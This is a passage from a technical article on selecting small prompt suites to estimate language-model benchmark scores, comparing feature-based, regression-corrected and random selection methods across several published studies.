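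If the model has a 2% risk of failure on every English request and a 30% risk on every Spanish one, its overall failure rate is 16%. But the estimate from these four prompts approaches 2% no matter how many times the evaluator runs them. With 100 runs of each prompt, every prediction from the linear model has a standard error of 1.4 percentage points, yet the predictions for Spanish requests are about 28 points too low. The same error would occur if the missing half were terse commands instead of full questions.

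Adding language as a fifth feature would reveal the gap before any prompts are run. The information matrix would have no inverse, because the evaluator could not estimate from the suite how Spanish changes the failure rate. Selecting prompts at random within topics also helps, because a stratified sample of 400 prompts would contain about 200 Spanish ones even if nobody had recorded the language.

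### What the features leave out

Let m(x) be the average of f over all pool prompts with the same features as x. Then

f(x) = m(x) + u(x),

where u(x) is the part of the behaviour that the features cannot express. In the example, m(x) is 16% for every request, and u(x) is −14 points for English and +14 points for Spanish. The topic labels explain none of the variation in f.

Selecting prompts by their features can control the error in m, but it provides no information about u. The error bounds account for u through the Lipschitz constant L and the misfit ε, but the evaluator cannot calculate either from the features. Anyone who claims that the suite covers the pool therefore needs to name the feature map and give evidence that u is small.

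### Features with the same information

Two evaluators who record the same facts about every prompt can choose different suites if they scale the features differently. Suppose a suite contains an English prompt of 100 tokens, and the candidates for the next prompt are an English prompt of 900 tokens and a Spanish prompt of 100 tokens. The features are length and a language code of 0 or 1. If length is measured in tokens, the candidates are at distances 800 and 1 from the existing prompt, so farthest-first traversal picks the long English prompt. If length is measured in thousands of tokens, the distances are 0.8 and 1, so it picks the Spanish prompt.

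D-optimality picks the Spanish prompt in both cases. More generally, replacing φ(x) by Aφ(x), where A is any invertible matrix, changes M to AMAᵀ. This multiplies the determinant of M by det(A)² for every suite, so the ranking of suites stays the same. The prediction variance does not change either, because the factors of A cancel:

(Aφ)ᵀ(AMAᵀ)⁻¹(Aφ) = φᵀM⁻¹φ.

Covering radii, facility location and Gaussian kernels all depend on distances or similarities, so rescaling the features can change which prompts they favor. The same is true of D-optimality when the evaluator replaces the information matrix M with M + λI, which is necessary if the suite has fewer prompts than features. An evaluator who uses a text embedding with many coordinates therefore has to decide how much each one counts, even if only by accepting the embedding model's own scale.

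### What each kind of feature requires

| Features | Needed beforehand | Work for a pool of N prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Text embeddings | An embedding model | N passes through that model |
| Category labels | A list of categories | N labels from people or a classifier |
| Demand ratings | A scoring guide for each kind of demand | 16N calls to a language model for 16 ratings |
| Reasoning traces | A model that can attempt the prompts | N written solutions and N embeddings |
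| Past models' answers | Ten or more earlier models, often hundreds | N graded answers from each model |
| Sparse-autoencoder features | A model with accessible activations and an autoencoder trained on them | N passes through the model, without generating answers |

Embeddings are the cheapest to obtain, but a low price is of little use if prompts with similar embeddings do not get similar results.

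### Text embeddings and the maximum-independent-set study

Kjorvezir, Djukanović and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Compression via Maximum Independent Set Prompt Selection on Proximity Graphs*, tested text embeddings on 2,987 prompts from four benchmarks. GPQA and MMLU-Pro contain knowledge questions, Omni-MATH contains competition mathematics, and IFEval tests whether a model follows instructions. The method works as follows:

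1. Compute an embedding of every prompt.
2. Choose a percentage between 10% and 95%, and link that share of all prompt pairs, starting with the closest.
3. Find the largest set of prompts in which no two are linked. Graph theorists call this a maximum independent set.

Every prompt outside the set is linked to a prompt inside it, because otherwise it could be added to the set. The covering radius is therefore at most the maximum distance at which prompts are linked. Unlike in k-center selection, the evaluator chooses this distance, and the number of prompts follows from it.

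The study combined six embedding models, three distance measures, six link percentages and four algorithms for finding the set, which gave 2,558 completed configurations. Kjorvezir and colleagues used published results for 66 language models to compare the models' ranking on each suite with their ranking on the full benchmark. The table gives Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings, and the average error in the models' scores in percentage points. The random suites had about the same sizes, and their correlations are averaged here over the four benchmarks.

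| Pairs linked | Average prompts kept | Ranking, independent set | Ranking, random | Score error, independent set | Score error, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 231 | 0.978 | 0.987 | 2.9 | 2.0 |
| 20% | 154 | 0.967 | 0.975 | 4.0 | 2.8 |
| 50% | 68 | 0.920 | 0.945 | 5.8 | 4.1 |
| 80% | 28 | 0.815 | 0.911 | 8.6 | 5.8 |
| 90% | 17 | 0.750 | 0.826 | 10.3 | 8.7 |
| 95% | 11 | 0.672 | 0.811 | 12.2 | 9.7 |

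With 20% of pairs linked, the suites left out 74% to 82% of the prompts and still reproduced the ranking well, but random suites did slightly better. In a stricter comparison, Kjorvezir and colleagues drew 1,000 random suites of exactly the same size for each configuration. Only 15.1% of the configurations matched or beat the median random suite.

The method spread prompts more evenly over categories without seeing the category labels. The study's recommended configuration uses the largest Qwen embedding model and links 20% of pairs. Its suites were more balanced than 92% to over 99% of random suites on the three benchmarks with labels. On MMLU-Pro, mathematics fell from 12.5% of the prompts to 5.6%, while biology rose from 5.9% to 12.3%. More even coverage helps an evaluator who wants results for every subject, but it makes the plain average a worse estimate of the score on the full benchmark.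 Across the four benchmarks, the recommended suites had score errors of 2.7 to 4.8 points, compared with 1.5 to 3.0 for random suites.

The average rank correlation also depended on the embedding model and the distance, ranging from 0.790 to 0.921 across the 18 combinations. For the largest Qwen model, switching from cosine distance to a Euclidean distance that divides each coordinate by its standard deviation raised the correlation from 0.860 to 0.921. The same switch made no difference for Nemotron, another large embedding model. Suite size probably explains part of the Qwen result, because the recommended configuration kept an average of 233 prompts per benchmark, compared with 154 across all configurations that linked 20% of pairs.

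Rerunning the randomised algorithms with different seeds gave nearly the same model rankings in 84.9% of configurations. An evaluator can therefore publish one suite without worrying much about the seed. But every run used the same embedding, so the agreement between runs doesn't show that the embedding captures what matters.

### Nearby prompts are not interchangeable

Kjorvezir and colleagues checked whether a selected prompt can stand in for its neighbours by pairing each omitted prompt with the nearest selected one. They measured a prompt's difficulty by the share of the 66 models that solved it, and correlated the difficulties of the paired prompts. They also counted how often a model solved both prompts in a pair or failed both.

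Neighbours tend to belong to the same category, so the study added two kinds of control pairs. One consists of random prompts from the same category. The other keeps the omitted prompt but replaces its neighbour with a random prompt of the same category and almost exactly the neighbour's difficulty. The results with 20% of pairs linked were:

| Benchmark | Difficulty correlation, neighbours | Difficulty correlation, same category | Same result, neighbours | Same result, matched controls |
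|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | 0.17 | 0.11 | 58.2% | 57.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.10 | 0.09 | 64.2% | 64.0% |
| Omni-MATH | 0.21 | 0.09 | 62.5% | 62.5% |

Random pairs had a difficulty correlation of zero, so the embeddings do contain some information about difficulty. Neighbours' official difficulty ratings in Omni-MATH, which do not depend on any model's results, also had a correlation of 0.44. But a correlation of 0.10 to 0.21 means that a neighbour's difficulty explains only about 1% to 4% of the variation in a prompt's own difficulty. Among prompts of the same category and difficulty, being close in the embedding made almost no difference, since neighbours and matched controls differed by at most 1.3 points in how often they had the same result, for every embedding model.

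These pairs all come from within one benchmark, where the prompts have much in common. A deployment pool that mixes recipes, contracts and code contains larger differences, which an embedding may capture more usefully. The controls contradict the narrower claim that a model's result on one chemistry question is good evidence of its result on the chemistry question nearest to it.

The same controls indicate that category labels explain about 10% of the variance in difficulty, a share roughly equal to the correlation between random prompts of the same category. Proportional allocation over these categories would therefore reduce the standard error of the average difficulty by only about 5%. In the study, stratified suites from MMLU-Pro had the same average score error as random ones, 1.7 points. Labels are more useful when the evaluator needs a separate result for each group. A failure rate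 for legal questions is also easier to understand than a radius of 0.3 in an embedding, which means little outside that embedding.

### Demand ratings

An evaluator can ask a language model to rate difficulty instead of relying on an embedding to record it. In *Scales++*, Bean, Seedat and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o rate each question from 0 to 5 on 16 kinds of demand, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the social sciences. They compressed the ratings to three dimensions, grouped the questions into clusters and tested models on the question nearest each cluster's centre. They then estimated the score by combining a weighted average of the results with predictions from 16 logistic regressions, one for each kind of demand.

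They tested the method on 28,659 questions from six benchmarks, using 95 language models. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

| Questions run | Random, stratified by benchmark | Scales++ |
|---|---|---|
| 71 | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 143 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| 287 | 2.1 | 1.9 |
| 573 | 1.4 | 1.4 |

The ratings clearly helped only with the smallest suite. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they reduced the average error across six models from 5.3 to 3.5 points with 1% of the questions, and from 3.2 to 2.9 points with 2%. The clustering estimate alone had an error of 3.4 points with 2% of the questions, so the advantage there came from the regressions.

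Rating a pool takes 16 calls per prompt, while running one model on the whole pool takes one. If all calls cost the same, the ratings are worthwhile only if the evaluator will reuse them for many models. Scales++ Lite, a version that needs less compute, trains a small network to predict the ratings from an open model's internal activations. It rated all 28,659 questions in under 20 minutes.

Some prompts also have identical features under these ratings. Only 52.3% of the questions in the mathematics benchmark GSM8K had a unique set of ratings, compared with at least 84% on the other five benchmarks. Such duplicates limit any claim about f(x) at every input, but an estimate of the mean can be accurate despite them. Bean and colleagues report that Scales++ still did better on GSM8K than methods based on past models' answers.

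### Reasoning traces

Two questions can use different words but require the same steps. *CoT-Core* (Pan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used a language model, Phi-4, to write a solution to each question, then embedded the question together with its solution. It kept solutions with wrong answers, since a failed attempt can still show what kind of reasoning a question requires.

Two physics questions in GPQA, one about a bubble chamber and the other about a spherical detector, both require a calculation with relativistic time dilation. Adding the solutions to the embedded text reduced the cosine distance between the questions from 0.55 to 0.21. Two other questions are about the same kind of spotted star but rely on different physical laws, and adding their solutions increased the distance from 0.20 to 0.39. A k-center or facility location method would therefore treat these pairs very differently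 depending on whether the embedding included the solutions.

The gain in accuracy was smaller than these examples might suggest. With 10% of each benchmark, the average errors for 100 held-out models were, in percentage points:

| Benchmark | Random | Clusters of questions | Clusters of questions with solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.5 | 2.4 | 2.1 |
| MMLU | 1.0 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |
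| GPQA | 8.0 | 8.6 | 7.3 |

With 20% of the questions, clustering with solutions included gave errors within about 0.2 points of those from random selection on all four benchmarks. On MMLU, the error from clustering the questions alone rose from 1.5 to 2.5 points when the suite doubled in size. Sampling noise falls as a suite grows, so the increase suggests bias.

The solutions need not come from a powerful model. On MMLU-Pro, a generator with one billion parameters did about as well as one with 72 billion at the smallest and largest of the three budgets tested. The level of detail in the solutions matters more. On GPQA, with 10% of the questions, removing hesitations and dead ends lowered the error from 7.3 to 6.7 points, but replacing all numbers and names with general terms as well raised it to 8.3. All four benchmarks consist of questions with definite answers. Pan and colleagues did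 not test whether embedding the "solution" helps for a request such as drafting an email, where the solution is the draft itself.

### Past models' answers

Features based on past models' answers relate most directly to behaviour, because two prompts are close when the same models succeed or fail on both. But a few models may not be enough to learn these features, as Yao and colleagues found with 18. The features can also be misleading when a new model fails in ways the earlier ones didn't.

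Kjorvezir and colleagues tried two methods of this kind. The first, anchor points, picks prompts whose results represent those of many others. They fitted it on 33 models and tested it on the other 33. At the suite sizes of the recommended configuration, its rank correlation averaged 0.971, compared with 0.983 for random selection.

The second method fitted an item response model to about 60 models at a time and used it to estimate the full scores of the rest. It needed 230 prompts across the four benchmarks for an average error of at most 3 points, and 625 for at most 2 points. Random suites had an average error of 3.1 points with 464 prompts and 1.9 points with 932. Using past answers seems to have reduced the number of prompts needed by a third to a half, although the methods divided their prompts differently among the benchmarks.

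Using results from more models does not guarantee a lower error than random selection. Bean and colleagues fitted item response models to results from 300 earlier models, but with 287 questions, the better of their two estimators had an error of 2.7 points, compared with 2.1 for random selection.

### Sparse-autoencoder features

A model's internal activations may record differences between inputs that affect that model but not a general text embedding. A sparse autoencoder learns to reconstruct a model's activations at one layer from a large dictionary of features (*Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, 2025). Only a few features are active for any one input, and researchers can often interpret a feature as a concept, such as a language or a topic.

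The Qwen Team's *Qwen-Scope* (2026) measures what share of a benchmark's features a random subset of its questions activates at least once. If this share rises quickly as the subset grows, and each question adds few new features, the benchmark counts as redundant. Across 17 benchmarks, this measure had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with how quickly random subsets reproduce the full ranking of 26 model checkpoints. Both measures tend to rise with the number of questions, so benchmark size could explain part of the correlation. SuperGPQA is an exception to this trend, with 26,529 questions and relatively low redundancy.

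The features can also show what one benchmark adds to another. MATH, a set of competition problems, activates 63% of the features that GSM8K activates, while GSM8K activates only 10% of MATH's. *Qwen-Scope* therefore concludes that a suite with MATH can drop GSM8K and lose little information for telling models apart. That is not enough for a coverage claim, because 37% of GSM8K's features would remain untested. Across 28 pairs of benchmarks, feature overlap correlated at 0.68 with the similarity of the models' scores, or 0.76 after adjustment for general ability.

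Li, Wu and colleagues (*Less is Enough*, 2026) found a correlation of 0.95 between the share of task-relevant features that a dataset activates and the performance of models trained on it. They also found similar features in Llama, Mistral and Qwen models, which suggests that one autoencoder might work for several models. But the correlation is for training data, where a model can learn from an example that activates a feature the dataset lacked. An evaluator who adds such an example only finds out how the model does on it.

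Neither study measured the error of an evaluation suite selected using autoencoder features. Counting active features also doesn't bound the error by itself. In the opening example, a suite with one Spanish prompt and 399 English ones would activate the features for both languages, but one prompt is too few to give a useful estimate of the failure rate for Spanish.

### Tests before claiming coverage

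**Agreement between neighbours.** The evaluator draws prompts at random from the pool, pairs each with the nearest selected prompt, runs both, and compares how often their results agree with how often the results of random pairs agree. This comparison is essential when failures are rare. With a failure rate of 2.9%, two random prompts have the same result 94% of the time, so 94% agreement between neighbours would be no evidence for the features. Adding pairs matched by category, as Kjorvezir and colleagues did, shows whether the embedding improves on simple labels.

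This test can use up much of a small budget. To have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.5 between neighbours' scores, the evaluator needs about 30 pairs, but a correlation of 0.2 requires about 200 pairs, or up to 400 runs. A few dozen pairs can therefore support a strong claim about a good feature map, but they are too few to distinguish a weak map from a useless one. If the pool already has graded answers from earlier models, the evaluator can use those for the test instead of making new runs.

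**Prediction of held-out prompts.** The evaluator fits a model to the suite's scores and uses it to predict the results of a separate random sample from the pool. The predictions should have a smaller squared error than predicting the overall average for every prompt. Even perfect predictions of f leave some error because the answers vary randomly, and the evaluator can measure this error by running some held-out prompts repeatedly.

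A held-out sample can also reveal what the features omit. In the example with four topics, the fitted model predicts a failure rate of 2%, but a random sample of 40 prompts would contain about six failures. Sorting those failures by language, length or style may show which feature is missing.

To check whether a coverage claim holds under different features, an evaluator can choose a suite with one feature map, compute its covering radius or MMD with another, and compare the result with those of random suites of the same size. This can be done before running any prompts. Measured by language, the four English prompts have the largest possible covering radius, as do only about one in eight random suites of four.

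An item can have very different neighbours under different maps. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) compared the nearest neighbours of single words in language models' internal states with those in two older representations, FastText and BERT. The language models shared 15% to 21% of neighbours with these older representations, and 51% to 56% with a consensus of other language models. Broader patterns can be more stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) repeated an analysis of 500 pairs of model responses with three embedding models, and found that the correlations between embedding similarity and other similarity measures were largely consistent.

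Three general-purpose embeddings may all miss the same property of the prompts, so the second feature map should be of a different kind from the first. For example, an evaluator who selected prompts by meaning could check the suite with language labels, prompt length and an embedding trained on writing style. Maps computed from the prompt's text will still miss anything outside it, such as the files an agent finds on a user's computer. To check for such gaps, the evaluator must either record those conditions or test a random sample of real sessions that reproduces them.

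## Do selected prompts beat random ones in experiments?

Researchers usually test selection methods on benchmarks that many language models have already answered in full. They split these models into source models and target models, which stand in for new ones. A method can use the source models' scores on every question, but only the target models' scores on the n questions it selects. It then estimates each target model's score on the whole benchmark, and the researchers measure the error against the true score, which they already know.

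A method has two steps, choosing which questions to run and computing an estimate from the results. The simplest method is to pick questions at random and average the scores. If a more elaborate method changes both steps and has a lower error, the gain may come entirely from how it computes the estimate.

How the models are split into source and target models also matters. If the split is random, the target models are about as capable as the source models, but developers often want to score a new model that is better than all the earlier ones.

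### Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks

Two methods from 2024 became standard comparisons. Anchor points, by Vivek and colleagues, describes each question by the source models' scores on it, groups the questions into n clusters and runs the most central question in each. The estimate is the average score on those questions, weighted by cluster size.

tinyBenchmarks, by Maia Polo and colleagues, first fits an item response model and clusters the questions by their fitted difficulties and required abilities. It then estimates the target model's abilities from the n results and predicts its answers to all the other questions. The final estimate mixes this prediction with the weighted average over clusters. The average gets more weight if the suite is large or if the item response model made large errors on held-out source models.

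Three later studies compared both methods with the plain average over random questions. *How Benchmark Prediction from Fewer Data Misses the Mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) used 50 questions from each of 19 benchmarks and scores from at least 84 models per benchmark. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (Bowyer, Locatelli and Cao, 2026) used 10% of the questions from seven benchmarks and 30 source models. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) used 70 benchmarks but only five source models in its main experiments. The table gives errors in percentage points. The studies measured error differently, so only numbers in the same row are comparable.

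| Study | Target models | Random average | Anchor points | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Similar to source models | 4.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Better than source models | 4.6 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| Bowyer and colleagues | Similar | 3.5 | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| Bowyer and colleagues | Better | 3.8 | 11.7 | 4.3 |
| Ling and colleagues, text benchmarks, 10% of questions | Similar | 3.2 | 6.8 | 3.3 |

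Anchor points did worse than random selection in every row. tinyBenchmarks clearly beat random selection only when there were dozens of source models and the target models resembled them.

Anchor points probably fail on better models partly because weak source models' scores do not distinguish hard questions from one another. Suppose every source model fails the same 20% of a benchmark. Those questions have identical scores, so they form one cluster, and a single question represents them all. A better model that solves half of them will either pass or fail that question, so the estimate is off by ten percentage points either way.

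### Regression and correction

Zhang and colleagues tested 11 methods, including several that change only how the score is estimated. One of these picks 50 random questions and fits a ridge regression (a linear regression that keeps the coefficients small) to predict a source model's full score from its 50 results. It then applies the same formula to the target model. Another version repeats this for 10,000 random subsets and keeps the subset that predicts best in cross-validation.

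Another method, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), fits a separate regression for each target model to predict that model's score on a question from the source models' scores on the same question. AIPW then uses the regression as the surrogate in a prediction-powered estimate.

To test better models, Zhang and colleagues used the bottom half of the models as sources and the top 30% as targets. The average errors, in percentage points, were:

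| Questions | Estimate | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar, 200 | Better models, 50 | Better, 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 4.8 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 2.0 |
| Random | Regression on full scores | 2.9 | 1.5 | 13.6 | 11.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Regression on full scores | 2.7 | 1.4 | 12.8 | 11.1 |
| Random | AIPW | 3.3 | 1.8 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

For similar models, regression reduces the error from 4.8 to 2.9 points with random questions. Searching through 10,000 subsets of questions reduces it only to 2.7, so almost all of the improvement comes from the regression rather than from selecting questions.

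For better models, the same regression has about three times the error of a plain average. It was fitted only to models with low scores, so its predictions stay too close to that range. Quadrupling the number of questions barely helps, because the error is mostly bias. AIPW avoids this bias by using the target model's own results to correct the predictions. It beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks, but its average advantage fell from 12.6% with 50 questions to 2.3% with 200.

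Zhang and colleagues also say that random sampling with twice as many questions beats every other method, even for similar models. Their own averages for similar models contradict this, because the plain average over 100 random questions has an error of 3.3 points, while regression with 50 has an error of 2.9. The claim does hold for better models, where 100 random questions give an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50.

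The gains also depend on how similar the target model's pattern of right and wrong answers is to those of the source models. Zhang and colleagues measured this similarity by how much more often two models got the same result on a question than their overall scores would produce by chance. Nearly every method, including AIPW, had larger errors on dissimilar models. AIPW's predictions are worse for such models, so its correction removes less of the variance. The plain average was about equally accurate for all models. *Beyond One-Size-Fits-All* likewise finds that fixed subsets rely on a consistency between source and target models that does not generalise well in practice.

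The number of source models limits how complicated the regression can be. A regression like AIPW's has one coefficient per source model, so it is hard to fit with a few dozen questions. *Learning More from Less* (2026) instead describes each question only by the share of source models that answered it correctly, and reports that this recovers rankings more reliably when there are few source models.

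### Choosing questions for a regression

Bowyer and colleagues treat the problem as feature selection, in which each question is a possible input to a regression and the full score is the output. A question is a useful input if its result is informative about the full score and does not duplicate the questions already in the suite. Their method, called minimum redundancy maximum relevance (mRMR), starts with the question whose results have the highest mutual information with the source models' full scores. It then repeatedly adds the question with the highest ratio of two quantities:

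- its mutual information with the full score;
- its average mutual information with the selected questions.

They make the estimate with a kernel ridge regression that also uses pairs of questions, since passing two particular questions together can indicate more than passing each one separately. The table gives root-mean-square errors in percentage points. "New family" means that none of the source models come from the same developer's family as the target models.

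| Questions | Estimate | Similar models | New family | Better models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Plain average | 3.5 | 3.3 | 3.8 |
| Random | AIPW | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.6 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets | Kernel regression | 2.3 | 2.3 | 11.2 |
| mRMR | Kernel regression | 1.9 | 1.9 | 11.4 |

With the same kind of regression, the mRMR questions gave 16% lower error on similar models than the best of 10,000 random subsets. Selection therefore helps here, but changing the estimation method helps more. Anchor points and tinyBenchmarks also improved when a regression was fitted to the questions they chose.

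Errors were again large for better models, and the rankings were also worse. Among similar models, the mRMR method put 8% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 12% for the plain average. Among better models, its error rate was 24%, while the plain average's was still 12%. A model from a new family did not cause this problem as long as its ability was within the range of the source models. The method therefore suits developers comparing checkpoints during training or trying different settings on a model of ordinary ability. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using it for models much better or worse than the source models.

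### BayesAME

Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues (2026) argue that non-random selection helps and that several methods reliably beat the average for random selection, even for better models. Their method from Google DeepMind, *BayesAME*, also automatically sets the number of questions to run.

The method first puts questions into the same bucket if every source model had the same score on them. It gives the target model an unknown ability θ for each bucket and assumes that all the abilities are jointly normal. Before any testing, the expected ability in a bucket is the source models' average score there. For right-or-wrong scores, the covariance between two buckets is

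α exp(−β × share of source models whose results differ between the buckets),

so the target model should do about equally well on two buckets if most source models did. The score on a question is the bucket's ability plus noise with variance N_b σ², where N_b is the number of questions in the bucket. The noise grows with the bucket so that a few answers from a large bucket don't settle the result for all of it.

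The method then works as follows:

1. Find the question whose answer would give the most information about the full score, and run it.
2. Update the abilities, and from them the estimated full score and its variance. Every few questions, also refit α and β to the scores so far.
3. Stop when the estimate has stayed within a chosen range over the last few questions and its 95% interval is narrower than a chosen width. Otherwise return to step 1.

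The information about a normally distributed quantity depends only on its variance, so the first step is to pick the question that most reduces the variance of the estimated mean, as in ProEval. The scores affect the width of the interval only through the refitted α and β.

Cordero Encinar and colleagues tried interval widths between 0.5 and 3 percentage points, which are hard to reach with a small suite. If a model answers half the questions correctly, a simple random sample would need about 3,150 of MMLU-Pro's 12,032 questions to get the width down to 3 points.

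BayesAME reverts to random selection when too many questions share a bucket. The source models give no reason to prefer one question in a bucket over another, but the target model may pass some and fail others, so a rule that concentrates on a few buckets could make the estimate worse. Ten source models can produce at most 1,024 patterns of right and wrong answers, so on MMLU-Pro they would always trigger this fallback. Adding source models helps only to a limited extent, because all the questions that every model gets right still share one pattern. When BayesAME selects at random, it also switches to an estimate that corrects its predictions with the observed errors, much as AIPW does.

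### Gains from selection and from the estimate

BayesAME's experiments separate the two gains by including a version that always picks questions at random. The table shows how much the random version reduced the error relative to the plain average, and how much BayesAME's selection rule then reduced the remaining error. The figures are averages over six benchmarks, using half of the available source models. Some benchmarks have right-or-wrong scores and others have a continuous score, usually the probability that the model gives to the correct answer.

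| Scores | Target models | Gain from the estimate | Further gain from selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right or wrong | Similar | 26% | 5% |
| Right or wrong | Better | 19% | 2% |
| Continuous | Similar | 38% | 14% |
| Continuous | Better | 28% | 12% |

The estimate contributes more than the selection in every row. With right-or-wrong scores, BayesAME reverted to random selection in seven of the 12 combinations of benchmark and target group, so selection gained nothing there. In the other five, selection reduced the error by 5% to 13%. Continuous scores rarely produce identical patterns, so the selection rule can tell more prompts apart. An evaluator whose grader only reports pass or fail will probably see gains closer to those in the first two rows.

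These figures combine the errors at every suite size up to the full benchmark and give large suites extra weight, so they are less relevant to a budget of a few hundred prompts than the 50-question and 200-question tests by Zhang and colleagues.

The two studies agree more than their conclusions suggest. Both find that, for better models, a corrected average beats the plain average and uncorrected predictions fail. With right-or-wrong scores, the random version of BayesAME came within 5% of a Bayesian version of AIPW in every case. In the BayesAME experiments on better models, ProEval (run without its rule for withholding doubtful estimates) and the regression on full scores had 4 to 16 times the error of the plain average.

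The two studies disagree about how much selection adds, but their results for similar models are not far apart. In the study by Zhang and colleagues, searching through 10,000 subsets reduced the regression's error by about 7%, close to BayesAME's gain on right-or-wrong scores. BayesAME's gain also extends to better models, where the regression methods do worse than random sampling.

All these methods describe questions by earlier models' results on them. Features taken from the question text have worked less well. Cordero Encinar and colleagues added prompt embeddings to BayesAME and found no tangible improvement, and most of the suites that Kjorvezir and colleagues built from embeddings did worse than random ones. Active testing has often beaten a simple random sample, but Liu, Zou and colleagues found that most of one such method's gain came from proportional allocation over strata.

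### Picking the best of many random suites

Ling and colleagues keep the plain average and change only the questions, which isolates the effect of selection. They start from the observation that language models tend to succeed and fail on the same questions. A random suite that happens to be easy raises all their scores together. If the models' scores have a standard deviation σ and an average correlation ρ across questions, this shared error has a standard deviation of about

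σ√(ρ/n)

when there are many models and the benchmark is much larger than the suite. With σ = 0.5, ρ = 0.3 and 400 questions, it is 1.4 percentage points. Testing more models on the same suite does not reduce it. Most random suites produce small errors, but an unlucky one gives misleading scores for nearly every model. The ranking suffers much less, because the shared error cancels out.

Their method, BestRand, tries to avoid the unlucky suites:

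1. Draw a random set of questions four times the size of the intended suite, and run five earlier models on it.
2. Compute each earlier model's average score on this set.
3. Draw 128 random suites from the set, and keep the one on which the five averages are closest to those on the whole set.
4. Run the new models on this suite and report their plain average scores.

Step 3 makes no further model calls. For a suite of 400 prompts, the preparation takes 5 × 1,600 = 8,000 runs of the earlier models, and the evaluator can reuse the results for every new model.

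Across budgets from 2% to 50% of each benchmark, BestRand reduced the average error from 3.5 to 2.9 points on 44 text benchmarks, and from 6.1 to 5.4 points on ten agent benchmarks. The reduction on the text benchmarks was about 16%, roughly the same as adding 40% more questions to a random sample. The method also made large errors less frequent, as intended.

The gain persisted when the new models differed from the five earlier ones. When BestRand used low-scoring models to choose the suite for high-scoring ones, its error was 1.7 points, compared with 2.0 for random selection and 2.5 for tinyBenchmarks. The results were almost the same when it used older models to choose the suite for newer ones. BestRand does not use regression to predict the final score, so it cannot pull a strong model's score down towards the weaker models' scores.

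One could also use the five earlier models' results to correct the estimate from a random sample, much as AIPW does. The main comparison does not include this alternative, so it shows that balanced suites beat plain random ones but not that balancing is the best use of the 8,000 runs.

### Choosing whole benchmarks

*Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) distinguishes running fewer questions from filling in missing benchmark scores. Smola studied the second task, in which a new model is run on a few whole benchmarks and a linear model predicts its scores on the rest. Every selection rule uses the same prediction formula, so the comparison isolates the effect of selection.

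*Explained variance*, one of the rules that Smola tested, uses the correlations between benchmarks across earlier models to pick which benchmarks to run on a new model. It minimizes the total unexplained variance of the other benchmarks, which is the trace of the matrix describing the remaining uncertainty about them. Facility location approximates this rule by counting, for each benchmark, only its correlation with the most similar selected one.

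The entropy criterion instead minimises the determinant of S. The determinant is a product, so halving a tiny variance reduces it as much as halving a large one, although halving the large one lowers the average squared error much more. Mutual information has a related problem, because it favours benchmarks that the others predict well, even if those benchmarks don't help to predict the others.

In an example from Smola, a collection contains three nearly identical chemistry tests and one test unrelated to the others. Selection by explained variance starts with a chemistry test, because its score also predicts the other two. Selection by entropy then adds the unrelated test, whose score is the hardest to predict, even though it reveals nothing about any other benchmark.

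The table gives the share of variance in the missing scores that the predictions explained after five benchmarks. Negative values mean the predictions were worse than using the average of earlier models.

| Collection of scores | Explained variance | Facility location | Mutual information | Entropy | Random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57 MMLU subjects | 0.920 | 0.919 | 0.906 | 0.913 | 0.890 |
| 56 text-embedding tasks | 0.790 | 0.767 | 0.767 | 0.746 | 0.744 |
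| 114 benchmarks from nine leaderboards | 0.593 | 0.614 | 0.465 | 0.503 | 0.563 |
| 49 benchmarks from papers and model cards | −0.085 | 0.053 | −0.059 | −0.300 | 0.120 |

Smola made 32 comparisons across eleven such collections, with three, five or ten selected benchmarks. Facility location was significantly better than entropy in 15, mutual information in 15 and random selection in 16, and was never significantly worse than any of them. In the last collection in the table, no rule significantly beat random selection, because too few models had scores on the same benchmarks to estimate the correlations. The estimated correlations implied that the benchmarks chosen by the explained-variance rule would account for 76% of the variance there, but predictions from them were worse than using the average, which an evaluator could not have known from the fitted model alone.

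In optimal design terms, entropy corresponds to D-optimality and explained variance to A-optimality, with the benchmark scores as the unknown quantities. A-optimality is also equivalent to I-optimality here, because the trace it minimizes is proportional to the average prediction variance over all benchmarks. The result supports choosing a criterion that matches the target. It does not show which rule is best for the worst-predicted benchmark, because the measure of success was an average.

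These results concern whole benchmarks, so they don't show that the same rules would choose good individual prompts. A benchmark score averages over many questions, so it is much less noisy than a single answer. Smola also found that when a selection ignored one group of benchmarks, it predicted that group no better than a random selection did.

### Groups and live traffic

All these experiments evaluate a suite by average scores or model rankings on a fixed set of questions. An accurate average can hide a large error for one group of requests. If unusual requests make up 10% of the pool, overestimating their failure rate by ten points raises the overall estimate by one point, and underestimating the rate for ordinary requests by 1.1 points cancels that. In the experiments by Yao and colleagues, facility location's errors for individual areas were two to three times its overall error. An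 evaluator who needs the worst group's failure rate therefore can't rely on a method's record with averages.

The experiments also treat the benchmark as the whole population. Reproducing a model's MMLU-Pro score to within a point is no evidence about requests that MMLU-Pro leaves out, and none of the studies here drew its questions from a log of current traffic.

To apply the methods to such a log, the evaluator would first need scores from earlier models. Running 30 source models on 100,000 logged prompts takes three million graded answers, while running 400 prompts instead of 1,000 on one new model saves only 600. BestRand needs only 8,000 graded answers for a suite of 400 prompts, but if the mix of requests changes, the evaluator has to draw a new set of prompts and run the earlier models again.

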